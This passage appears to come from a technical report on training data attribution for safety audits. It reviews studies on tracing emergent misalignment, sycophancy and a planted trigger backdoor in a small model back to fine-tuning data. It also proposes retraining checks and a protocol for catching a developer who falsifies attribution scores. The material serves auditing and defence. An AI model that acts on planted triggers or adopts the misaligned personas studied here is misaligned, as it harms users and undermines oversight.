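Training on small subsets shows the additive model's failure more clearly. A random 5 percent of the data, or 295 examples, produced a slightly higher harmful-answer rate than all 5,900, whereas an additive model would predict a rate of about 2 percent. The most influential 5 percent produced a rate of up to 60 percent, and the least influential 5 percent about 20 percent. Training on only the least influential examples therefore makes a model more harmful, but removing them from the full dataset also increases harmfulness. An additive model can't represent both effects because it gives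 each example a single fixed score.

Training on a random 1 percent of the examples caused little misalignment, but this may be due more to the length of training than to the examples. At 16 examples per step, 59 examples provide fewer than four full steps, and the learning rate takes ten steps to reach its maximum. When the researchers repeated the examples to keep the number of steps constant, the most influential 1 percent restored most of the harmful-answer rate, while the least influential 1 percent barely raised it.

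An additive model can still fit all the career-advice removals if its constant is 45 instead of zero. One set of scores that works is +5 for the most influential fifth, +5 for the middle three fifths together and −10 for the least influential fifth. These scores sum to zero, and the additive model correctly predicts harmful-answer rates of 45, 40 and 55 percent for the random, most influential and least influential removals. But it also predicts that a language model trained on none of the bad advice would give harmful answers 45 percent of the time. Such an additive model might help a developer predict the effects of small changes to this dataset, but not how much data the developer must remove to end the behavior.

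### Attribution scores and harmfulness classifiers

Paulo and colleagues also repeated the experiment with equal amounts of good and bad advice, which made the classifier's task easier. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered the harmful-answer rate slightly more than removing those that WildGuard ranked highest. Fewer of the examples removed using EK-FAC were bad advice, but those that were apparently had a larger effect on the model's behavior.

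A similar experiment gave a less favorable result. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used several methods to choose 6,000 examples for removal, then retrained:

| How they chose the examples | Financial examples removed | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
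| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similar shifts in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a simple classifier of activations) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

Each rate comes from 800 answers, and after accounting for sampling error, EK-FAC did no better than random removal. It also did worse than the activation method, even though it removed more of the financial examples. Counting the bad examples removed is therefore a poor way to predict a removal's effect.

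The judge left 163 financial examples in the data, but the retrained model gave no harmful answers. In the career-advice experiment, 295 examples were enough to restore the full effect. The models and datasets were different, but another likely reason for the different results is that the 163 examples were mixed with 5,837 ordinary conversations, while the 295 were used alone. If harmless data can suppress the effect of harmful data, an auditor has to test the two together.

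Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, made the bad examples much rarer. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe ones at the top. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. They then added 66 to 121 safe look-alikes, in which the user makes a dangerous request and the answer refuses it. The attribution scores below come from Llama 3.2 1B:

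| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS (gradient similarity adapted to the Adam optimizer) | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |

The look-alikes hardly affected the two classifiers, but the other methods often mistook them for unsafe examples. This error is serious because a developer who deletes refusals may make the model less safe. Still, Jiao and colleagues report that models retrained without the 30 examples LESS ranked highest were safer than models retrained without those chosen by strong baseline methods. Detection scores, like counts of bad examples, are not enough to tell which removal works best.

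Even finding and removing every unsafe training example would have had a limited effect. With those examples in its training data, Llama 3.2 1B gave answers with the worst possible safety grade to 17 to 68 percent of test prompts, depending on the test set. Without them, the range was 11 to 52 percent. The rate was only 5 to 16 percentage points lower. Most of the harmful answers therefore had some other cause, and an auditor who found every unsafe example would not have explained them.

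### Scoring data for a trait instead of an answer

Influence functions usually trace the probability of particular answers, so they can favor training examples that share irrelevant details with those answers. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace a trait instead. They take a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" and measure how strongly the activations a(x) on a test input x point in that direction. The score of training example i is then proportional to

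∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

This is an ordinary influence function with a different outcome, so the scores still add up by construction.

The retraining tests used two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The four datasets contained insecure code, bad medical advice, extreme opinions and wrong solutions to math problems, each mixed with an equal amount of benign data. A language model graded the retrained models for evil and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) on a scale from 0 to 100. In every setting, removing the training examples with the highest influence scores substantially lowered the trait, and Concept Influence generally worked better than ordinary influence functions.

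Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent of examples sometimes produced a more "evil" model than training on everything. On the insecure-code dataset, the evil score was near 1 with all the data and about ten times as high with the selected subset. This resembles the result for career advice but is weaker evidence of interactions, because half the data was benign and may simply have lowered the evil score.

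Kowal and colleagues also tried scores that take less compute. The simplest, Vector Filter, measures how strongly an example's activations point along v, without using gradients. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, and often did about as well. But it sometimes failed completely on the math dataset, where the training examples had little in common with the evil answers.

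To see what kinds of training examples each method ranked highly, the researchers grouped the examples using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. One test answer recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. For this answer, ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while Concept Influence favored groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The second list looks more relevant, but that does not prove that those examples caused the behavior. The researchers then removed whole groups and retrained the model, and removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence again had the larger effect. This test removes related examples together, as an audit would, but the researchers ran it on only one model and one dataset.

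Another test used real training data from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent that Vector Filter rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same ability score of 67. This is a good result for a developer, although all these evil scores are very low. Some of the improvement may come from using less data, since the evil score rose with the size of the training set.

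### Internal features behind harmful answers

Miles Wang and others traced emergent misalignment to features inside the model that resemble an evil persona. Paulo and colleagues note that intervening on these features while the model was answering could raise or lower misalignment but not eliminate it. The features therefore help cause the misalignment, but other features may also contribute, or later layers may compensate when these are disabled.

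Casademunt and others instead ablated unwanted concepts during fine-tuning. The model still learned the narrow task but became less misaligned than it did without the ablation. Ablating a feature during training gives better evidence of how a model would have developed without it than ablating it afterward.

A model's features can also help trace a behavior to its training data. Kowal and colleagues trained a very small (33-million-parameter) language model to write hostile messages after seeing a trigger and behave normally otherwise. They compared the model's features before and after this training to find new ones, without using any knowledge of the trigger. They ranked training examples by their influence on the new features. The ranking scored 0.946 on the same scale as the *DATE-LM* results, where a random ranking would have scored 0.5 because half of the examples contained the trigger.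 This is encouraging for audits of unknown backdoors, but the backdoor was crude, and the test measured how well the ranking detected the examples with the trigger, not the effect of removing them.

### Disagreement between models and between methods

Scores calculated on one model transfer only partly to another. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families on the same bad advice, and all of them became misaligned. For car advice, the rank correlations between most models' scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. For career and education advice, some were negative. Scores from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores still changed its behavior, but less than filtering with OLMo's own. Models from the same family were not consistently better substitutes.

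The choice of attribution method matters too. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, internal representations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Rankings from different types of method had little in common. This held across models and datasets, which suggests that the methods measure different things, rather than the same thing with different noise. The study did not retrain any models without the high-scoring examples, so it does not show which methods are right.

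It also reports that the overall correlation between the rankings from gradient similarity and influence functions was negligible, but that one method's scores could predict fairly accurately which of two documents the other would rank higher. The prediction rule can flip direction for each test question, so it is also accurate when the two rankings are exact opposites. An accuracy of 0.75, for example, corresponds to a Kendall's τ of either 0.5 or −0.5. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the methods agree on some questions and reverse each other on others. This explanation is simpler than Schoenegger and Roth's suggestion that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. An auditor could not ignore such reversals, because the methods would disagree about whether removing a document makes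 the behavior better or worse.

### What influential examples contain

An auditor may also want to read the highest-scoring documents to find out what the model learned from them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether such documents contain the relevant information, using grammar and facts instead of harmful behavior. They trained small language models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a given grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test items that the model got right when trained with those sentences and wrong when trained without them, and checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences highly.

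For phrases such as "there are few," up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself," at most 30 percent did, although a simple word search found only relevant sentences. For facts, the figure was at most 35 percent. One model's top ten sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" usually mentioned only one of the two places. Some fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, probably because the scoring method gives extra weight to single words in short texts.

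A low percentage means that an auditor can't assume the documents at the top of the list state what the model learned. The scores could still be right, because many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant.

Deleting every document that seems to state a dangerous fact may not stop a model from answering correctly. For each fact their models had learned, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence their filter found that mentioned both places or people involved. If one of the two was rarely mentioned, they also deleted sentences that mentioned it alone. One model had learned about 113 of 601 facts, and filtering eliminated 52 of them. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of 3,221, and filtering eliminated 261, so more than half of the learned facts survived in both cases. However, the filter may have missed some alternative names, the models may have guessed some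 answers from related facts, and each condition used only one training run.

### Behaviors that filtering did not remove

The effects of ordinary fine-tuning can be harder to trace to particular examples than the effects of a dataset of bad advice. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 general examples and studied seven behaviors that became more common, including giving politically liberal answers, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they removed the 10 or 25 percent of examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and compared the results with those of random removal. Targeted removal usually did no better, except for the behavior of refusing harmful requests.

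The phrase about feelings is the most surprising case, because removing 10 percent of the data did not make the model say it any less, even though only about 0.2 percent of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern." Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviors to some degree. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already acquired many of them as part of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning on conversations could bring out. If so, no small set of fine-tuning examples would be responsible for those behaviors, and an accurate attribution method would not find one.

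Refusal was different. It did not increase when the model trained only on coding problems, but it did when the researchers added the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. Removing these examples also weakened refusal, so the evidence comes from both adding and removing them.

### Rewriting influential examples

When deleting high-scoring examples has little effect, either the scores identified the wrong examples or deletion was too weak an intervention. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to separate these explanations by selecting 2.5 percent of a fine-tuning dataset and comparing three changes to those examples: deleting them, doubling their weight, or keeping the user's request and rewriting the answer. Their main experiments tested whether four models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Rewriting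 had strong effects in the intended direction, while deleting and reweighting had weak and inconsistent effects.

The test was repeated on safety refusals with OLMo 2 7B. The table shows the model's scores on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where higher is safer. The model scored 0.841 when trained on the unmodified data.

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal most | Predicted to weaken refusal most | Random |
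|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting examples with opposite predicted effects gave the same score, and doubling their weights moved the scores in the opposite directions from those predicted. Rewriting the answers to comply with harmful requests lowered the score far more, especially for the examples predicted to strengthen refusal. However, rewriting these examples did not consistently have a larger effect than rewriting random ones. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting the examples predicted to strengthen refusal lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, and rewriting random ones lowered it to 0.346.

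Rewriting the answers as refusals modestly improved safety on several tests but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. When the researchers rewrote the examples predicted to strengthen refusal, the score on a test of unnecessary refusals, where lower is worse, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can identify useful places to intervene even when deleting examples has little effect. That may help a developer who wants to change a model's behavior, but it doesn't help an auditor show where the behavior came from. Rewriting an answer removes one example and adds another, and the new answer may account for most of the effect. If a model becomes dangerous after someone rewrites the refusals in its training data, it has learned from the rewritten answers, whatever the originals contributed.

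## Verifying an attribution before relying on it

Retraining has often contradicted attribution scores, so an auditor should treat a flagged set of examples as a hypothesis and test it. The checks below suit a fine-tuning dataset and assume 12 training runs for each version of the data. An auditor who gets any result in the last column should not make the claim being checked.

| Check | Training runs | Stop if |
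|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim and the removal that would test it | 0 | no possible result would refute the claim |
| Retrain on all the data | 12 | the behavior does not come back |
| Remove the flagged set, random sets and matched sets | 36 | removing the flagged set does no more than removing the others |
| Put the flagged set into harmless data | 36 | it produces no more of the behavior than a matched set does |
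| Remove near neighbors, alone and with the flagged set | 36 | the joint effect is far from the sum of the separate effects |
| Try new prompts and look for side effects | 0 | the drop disappears on new prompts, or the model has become worse in general |

### Writing down the claim

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a claim about influence into three parts: the behavior, the change to the data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a model. A claim with all three might read: "Deleting these 400 examples and repeating the fine-tuning from the same checkpoint lowers the share of harmful answers to these 60 questions by at least 5 points, on average over seeds." The auditor should set the questions and the grading cutoff before training any models. Otherwise, the auditor could easily settle on whichever version of the claim the results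 favor.

An auditor who picks the wrong outcome to measure will flag the wrong examples, however accurate the calculation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions with explanations, after giving some examples wrong answers and others mismatched explanations. Scores for the answer detected the wrong answers well (0.64 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while scores for the loss on the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. The order was reversed for mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity reached 0.596 when it used the explanation and 0.242 when it used the margin between answers.

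### Targeted, random and matched removals

The first runs should use all the data. If the behavior does not reappear, the auditor has the wrong data or an incomplete training recipe, and there is no behavior to attribute yet. These runs also show how much the harmful-answer rate varies between seeds, which determines how many runs the later comparisons need.

The main comparison is between removing the flagged set and removing random sets of the same size. To detect a difference of d points when the standard deviation between seeds is s, with 80 percent power and a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, each arm needs about

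n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

runs. For a 5-point difference and an assumed spread of 4 points, this gives 10.04, so 10 to 11 runs per arm. The formula treats the spread as known. A t-test, which estimates it from the same runs, has just under 80 percent power with 11 runs and about 83 percent with 12. If the spread is really 8 points, the auditor needs 41 runs per arm, and detecting a 2-point difference with a spread of 4 takes 63. Making several comparisons also raises the number. With four of them and a correspondingly stricter threshold, a 5-point difference requires 15 runs per arm.

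Drawing a new random set for every run is best, and it takes no extra computation. But random sets can be too easy to beat. If a dataset is mostly harmless, almost any method that finds harmful examples will beat them, including a simple classifier. The auditor should therefore also remove matched sets, pairing each flagged example with an unflagged one on the same topic that a classifier rates about equally harmful. The difference between the effects of removing the flagged examples and removing their matches shows what the attribution scores add. In the career-advice experiment by Paulo and colleagues, every example was bad advice on the same subject, so their random sets were already roughly matched.

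*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in 2026 by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, compared its method with removing random training data, using a behavior that nobody had planted. During preference training, in which a model learns to favor one answer in each pair, the open language model OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests, but only when they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers averaged the changes in the model's activations on 150 such requests, ranked 378,000 training pairs by similarity to that average, and removed the top 30,000. Retraining without them cut harmful responses by 63 percent, more than removing random pairs or those ranked highest by gradients or a language-model judge. But the gradient and judge rankings did better for the smallest removal, so the best method may depend on how many pairs are removed.

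### Adding the flagged set to harmless data

Removing examples tests whether they are necessary for the behavior. The auditor should also test whether they are sufficient, because an example can be one without being the other. Either duplicate document from the first section can produce the behavior alone, so the behavior remains when only one is removed. The half-documents produce the behavior only together, so removing either one eliminates it.

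To test whether the flagged set can produce the behavior, an auditor can swap it into a harmless dataset the same size as the original and train a model on the result. This is better than training on the flagged set alone, because a small set may provide too few training steps, or have a larger effect alone than among harmless examples. The test needs two controls, one model trained on only the harmless data and one trained on the harmless data with a matched set swapped in. If the flagged set produces much of the behavior in this test but removing it from the original data changes little, the original data probably contain other examples that can produce the same behavior.

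### Searching for substitutes

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that attribution scores are a poor way to find substitutes. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each one. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 percent of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10 percent of the right ones appeared in its top 50. EK-FAC's figures were 70 and 45 percent. Keyword search did well in both cases, but the invented facts contained distinctive words that made this easy, and it would do worse on paraphrases or translations.

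Part of the problem was the loss function. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

The usual training loss scales the log-odds gradient on each token by 1 − p. When the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, this factor shrinks the gradient on that token a hundredfold, and the gradients from the rest of the document outweigh it. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient instead and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, this raised the share of those documents that gradient similarity found from 1 percent to 100 percent. They also tested the log-odds change on an existing benchmark of real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining with eight seeds. At the largest removal, the drop in accuracy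 for TRAK grew from 8 to 40 percent. An auditor whose removals have little effect should therefore try better scores before concluding that the data are not responsible.

The auditor can look for near neighbors by searching by keyword and by meaning. Recomputing the scores on a model trained without the flagged set also helps, because a duplicate that scored zero while the other copy was present may score highly once that copy is removed. The auditor then removes the neighbors alone, the neighbors together with the flagged set, and random sets of the combined size. These runs and those already made complete the four-arm comparison described earlier. If the joint removal has a much larger effect than the separate removals suggest, the flagged set was only part of a larger group, and the auditor should search again. Each further round takes another 36 runs.

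### New prompts and side effects

Scores calculated from particular answers may reflect the wording of those answers, so the auditor should calculate scores on one set of prompts and measure the effect of removal on another. Goodfire built its ranking from 150 generated prompts and tested the retrained models on 120 requests from real conversations. The second set should also contain different kinds of prompts. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from one category of question, such as questions about the model's worldview, worked almost as well on other categories.

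A lower harmful-answer rate can also mean that the model has stopped working. When Rosser and Lee removed the examples that a probe had ranked highest for discussing ethical frameworks, the behavior became less common. But on all the other behaviors, too, the retrained model resembled the model before fine-tuning, so it had apparently just failed to become an assistant. The auditor should compare the retrained model's general ability and refusals of harmless requests with those of the models trained without random sets of examples, which requires no more training. In the Goodfire experiment, removing the flagged pairs did not noticeably reduce scores on math or following instructions, but slightly increased unnecessary refusals.

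### A worked audit

In this invented example, a developer fine-tunes a model on 20,000 examples, after which 30 percent of its answers to the test questions are harmful. An attribution method flags 400 examples and predicts that removing them will lower the rate by 3 points. The auditor finds 600 near neighbors and trains 12 models on each of ten versions of the data. The spread between seeds is again 4 points.

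| Training data | Harmful-answer rate on new prompts |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 examples | 30% |
| Without the 400 flagged examples | 22% |
| Without 400 random examples | 30% |
| Without 400 matched examples | 27% |
| Without the 600 neighbors | 28% |
| Without the flagged examples and the neighbors | 6% |
| Without 1,000 random examples | 29% |
| 20,000 harmless examples | 2% |
| Harmless, with the 400 flagged examples swapped in | 15% |
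| Harmless, with 400 matched examples swapped in | 7% |

The difference between any two rows has a 95 percent interval of about ±3.4 points. Removing the flagged set lowered the rate by 8 points more than removing random examples, and by 5 points more than removing matched ones. The auditor can therefore rank this set above comparable sets of the same size, but can't extend that ranking to each example in it. The auditor can also state the size of the effect if the claim specifies that all the other data were in place. That claim should use the measured 8 points, not the 3 points that the scores predicted.

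The removal claim fails for the 400 flagged examples, since the rate is still 22 percent without them. Removing them alone lowered the rate by 8 points and removing their neighbors alone lowered it by 2, but removing both groups lowered it by 24. The interaction is 30 − 22 − 28 + 6 = −14 points, with a standard error of 2.3, so the two groups are clearly redundant. This is why most of the behavior remained when only the flagged set was removed. The auditor can report that removing all 1,000 examples eliminates most of the behavior but not all of it, since the rate is still 4 points higher than with harmless data. The exhaustiveness claim is false for the flagged set and probably for the larger group too.

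If each run takes two hours on one H100 graphics processor, the 120 runs take 240 hours and cost $600 at Goodfire's assumed rate of $2.50 an hour. Scoring the 378,000 preference pairs cost Goodfire about $30 with its own method (excluding the cost of building it), $320 with gradients and $500 with a language-model judge. For small fine-tuning datasets, then, verifying an attribution need not cost much more than producing it. Repeating even one pretraining run of a large model would cost far more.

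Other results would have supported other claims:

| Result | What the auditor may claim |
|---|---|
| Removing the flagged set does no more than removing random sets | Nothing yet, since substitutes may be hiding an effect |
| It does more than random sets but no more than matched sets | This kind of example matters, but not that the flagged ones matter most |
| It does more than both, but the behavior persists | The ranking claim for the set, and the effect-size claim for this removal |
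| The rate falls to the level of harmless data | The removal claim as well, for this training recipe |
| The same, and the flagged set restores the full rate in harmless data | Exhaustiveness as well, but only for the combinations tested |
| The rate falls, and so does general ability | None of the four claims |

For the fourth and fifth rows, the auditor should report the largest effect that the interval allows. A statistically insignificant difference from harmless data isn't enough, because with 12 runs per arm, a remaining effect of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. No practical number of runs can fully establish exhaustiveness, since it covers every combination of the remaining examples.

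The first row is also hard to interpret unless the auditor knows that the method can find a cause when there is one. Rosser and Lee therefore tested their methods on a dataset to which they had added risky financial advice, before concluding that most of the ordinary behaviors they studied were hard to filter out. EK-FAC did only slightly better than random removal on this test, so its failures on the other behaviors are weak evidence about the data. The language-model judge's failures are more informative because it eliminated the planted behavior.

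### When full retraining is impossible

Repeating only the last stage of training is the best substitute. Goodfire could do this because OLMo 2's developers had published the checkpoint from just before preference training. The result supports claims about the preference data, given what the model had already learned. It can't show that the model would lack the behavior if developers had also filtered the data in earlier stages.

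Repeating only one training stage can leave a serious gap when the same material appears in several. Rosser and Lee filtered fine-tuning data that was partly adapted from a collection the model had already seen, so versions of the removed examples may have remained in the earlier data. When they repeated two of the removals from a checkpoint that predated this exposure, filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for the habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. An auditor who can repeat only one stage should at least search the earlier data for substitutes for the removed examples.

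Scaling down the fine-tuning weakens the claim further. To save computation, Rosser and Lee used about 1 percent of the original fine-tuning data and trained a small set of added parameters. About 49 percent of the resulting model's responses passed a basic check that they were usable assistant answers, compared with 98 percent for the published model. A removal that fails on the smaller-scale version might still work on the published model.

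If the auditor has to use a smaller proxy model, the finding applies only to the proxy until at least one run on the large model confirms it. Khaddaj and colleagues found that small and large language models agreed less on many individual questions than on whole test sets, especially for SQuAD, which matters because an audit may depend on a handful of prompts. Agreement on average losses also did not guarantee equally good choices of training data. When the researchers used proxies to select that data, the benefit to the large model began to shrink once the proxy used about a quarter of the large model's training compute. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from one Qwen model sometimes worked well on a second, while the second model's scores worked less well on the first.

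Component ablation needs no retraining. It can show that the finished network relies on certain components for its harmful answers, but it can't show which documents produced those components or that a network trained without those documents would be safe. The auditor should try more than one replacement value and ablate suspected backup components together with the main ones.

### Checking scores that a developer supplies

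Sometimes only the developer has enough compute to calculate the scores. An outside auditor could draw random subsets, train a model on each, and check that the scores predict the outcomes with a small error. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, explain that this is not enough, because an error that looks acceptable may be much larger than the best scores would give. If the mean squared error is 0.22 and other scores would have achieved 0.022, the developer has supplied bad ones. Their example is a company that pays people for data in proportion to the scores and halves every score to save money. In a safety audit, a developer might instead lower the scores of data that it wants to keep using.

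They propose checking how far the scores are from the best possible additive model:

gap = (error of the supplied scores) − (error of the best additive scores)

The second error is the residual. The auditor can estimate it from pairs of overlapping subsets, as described earlier, without calculating the best scores. Doing this alone takes a number of training runs that grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the largest gap the auditor will accept. The protocol therefore moves most of the runs to the developer. The paper calls the developer the prover and the auditor the verifier.

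1. The auditor chooses the overlapping subsets and a random seed for each, and sends them to the developer. The auditor secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The developer trains a model on every subset with the given seed, then returns the models and the attribution scores.
3. The auditor repeats the marked runs. If any result does not match the developer's, the auditor rejects the scores.
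4. If they all match, the auditor uses the developer's models to estimate the residual.
5. The auditor trains models on further random subsets that the developer has never seen, and measures the error of the supplied scores on them.
6. The auditor accepts the scores if their error exceeds the estimated residual by no more than ε/2.

The number of training runs the auditor needs now grows as 1/ε², regardless of the dataset's size. For an outcome with a variance of about 1 and a permitted gap ε of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the developer trains about 1,000 models, and the auditor repeats 100 of those runs and trains another 100 models. If the developer falsified 30 of the 1,000 results, the chance that the auditor repeats none of those 30 runs is about 4 percent. With only 10 false results, the chance of missing them all is about 35 percent, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that so few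 can't distort the residual estimate by much. Checking many outcomes at once adds relatively few runs, because the number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of outcomes.

The guarantee applies to the overall error, so a false score for a single document can go undetected. Changing a document's score from w to zero raises the error by p(1 − p)w². At an inclusion rate of 0.5, hiding a score of 0.4 adds only 0.04, which would probably pass in the example. To be sure of catching a hidden score of 0.1, the auditor would need a permitted gap below 0.0025, which requires about 160,000 training runs. If the auditor suspects a particular document, removing it and retraining takes far fewer runs.

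The spot checks work best if the same data and seed always produce the same model, but parallel computation on graphics processors can introduce small differences. The auditor may then have to accept models that behave alike but aren't identical, and a dishonest developer could exploit that tolerance. The paper omits the constant b from the additive model. An auditor should include it, because the residual formula assumes it and honest scores could otherwise fail the test. The results so far are theoretical, but the protocol also applies to component scores and may be easier to use there because each measurement is only a forward pass.

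Scores that pass the protocol are close to the best additive scores, but the effects themselves may not add up. At an inclusion rate of 0.9, the best scores for the two duplicate documents would pass with a gap of zero, although they badly underestimate the effect of removing both. The developer should therefore report the scores, the residual, and the inclusion rate at which the residual was measured. In this example, though, the residual is also very small, so the auditor still has to test the removal of both documents directly.

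### Access to data, checkpoints and computation

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim.

| Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Removing data from one training stage | that stage's data, the checkpoint before it, the training code and settings, and computation for about 12 runs per arm |
| Searching for substitutes | searchable access to the data from every stage |
| Calculating scores from derivatives | the model's weights and the candidate training examples |
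| Ablating components | the model's weights |
| Checking the developer's scores | the data and training recipe, plus enough computation for the auditor's share of the runs |

Most leading AI companies keep their training data private. Publishing it could help competitors, invite copyright claims and reveal personal or licensed material. Little is publicly known about what these companies would show an auditor in confidence. Much of the evidence on removing harmful data therefore comes from OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints.

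A company unwilling to hand over its data could let the auditor work on its premises, or train the models itself under the auditor's instructions. The auditor would choose the sets to remove, without saying which are flagged and which are random, and repeat some of the runs. In the worked audit, if the company had falsified 12 of the 120 runs, repeating a random 24 would give a 94 percent chance of exposing it.

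All of this assumes that the developer has provided the same data the model was trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* describes protocols for proving this, including a way for the developer to commit to a random seed in advance. Cryptography could in principle prove it without revealing the data, but existing demonstrations are small. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* tested its method on a table of credit-card customers with at most 23 features, and each training step needed a proof of up to about 80 kilobytes. Such a proof also wouldn't show that the scores are good, since, as Karchmer and colleagues point out, a developer can carry out every calculation correctly on badly chosen subsets and still get poor scores.
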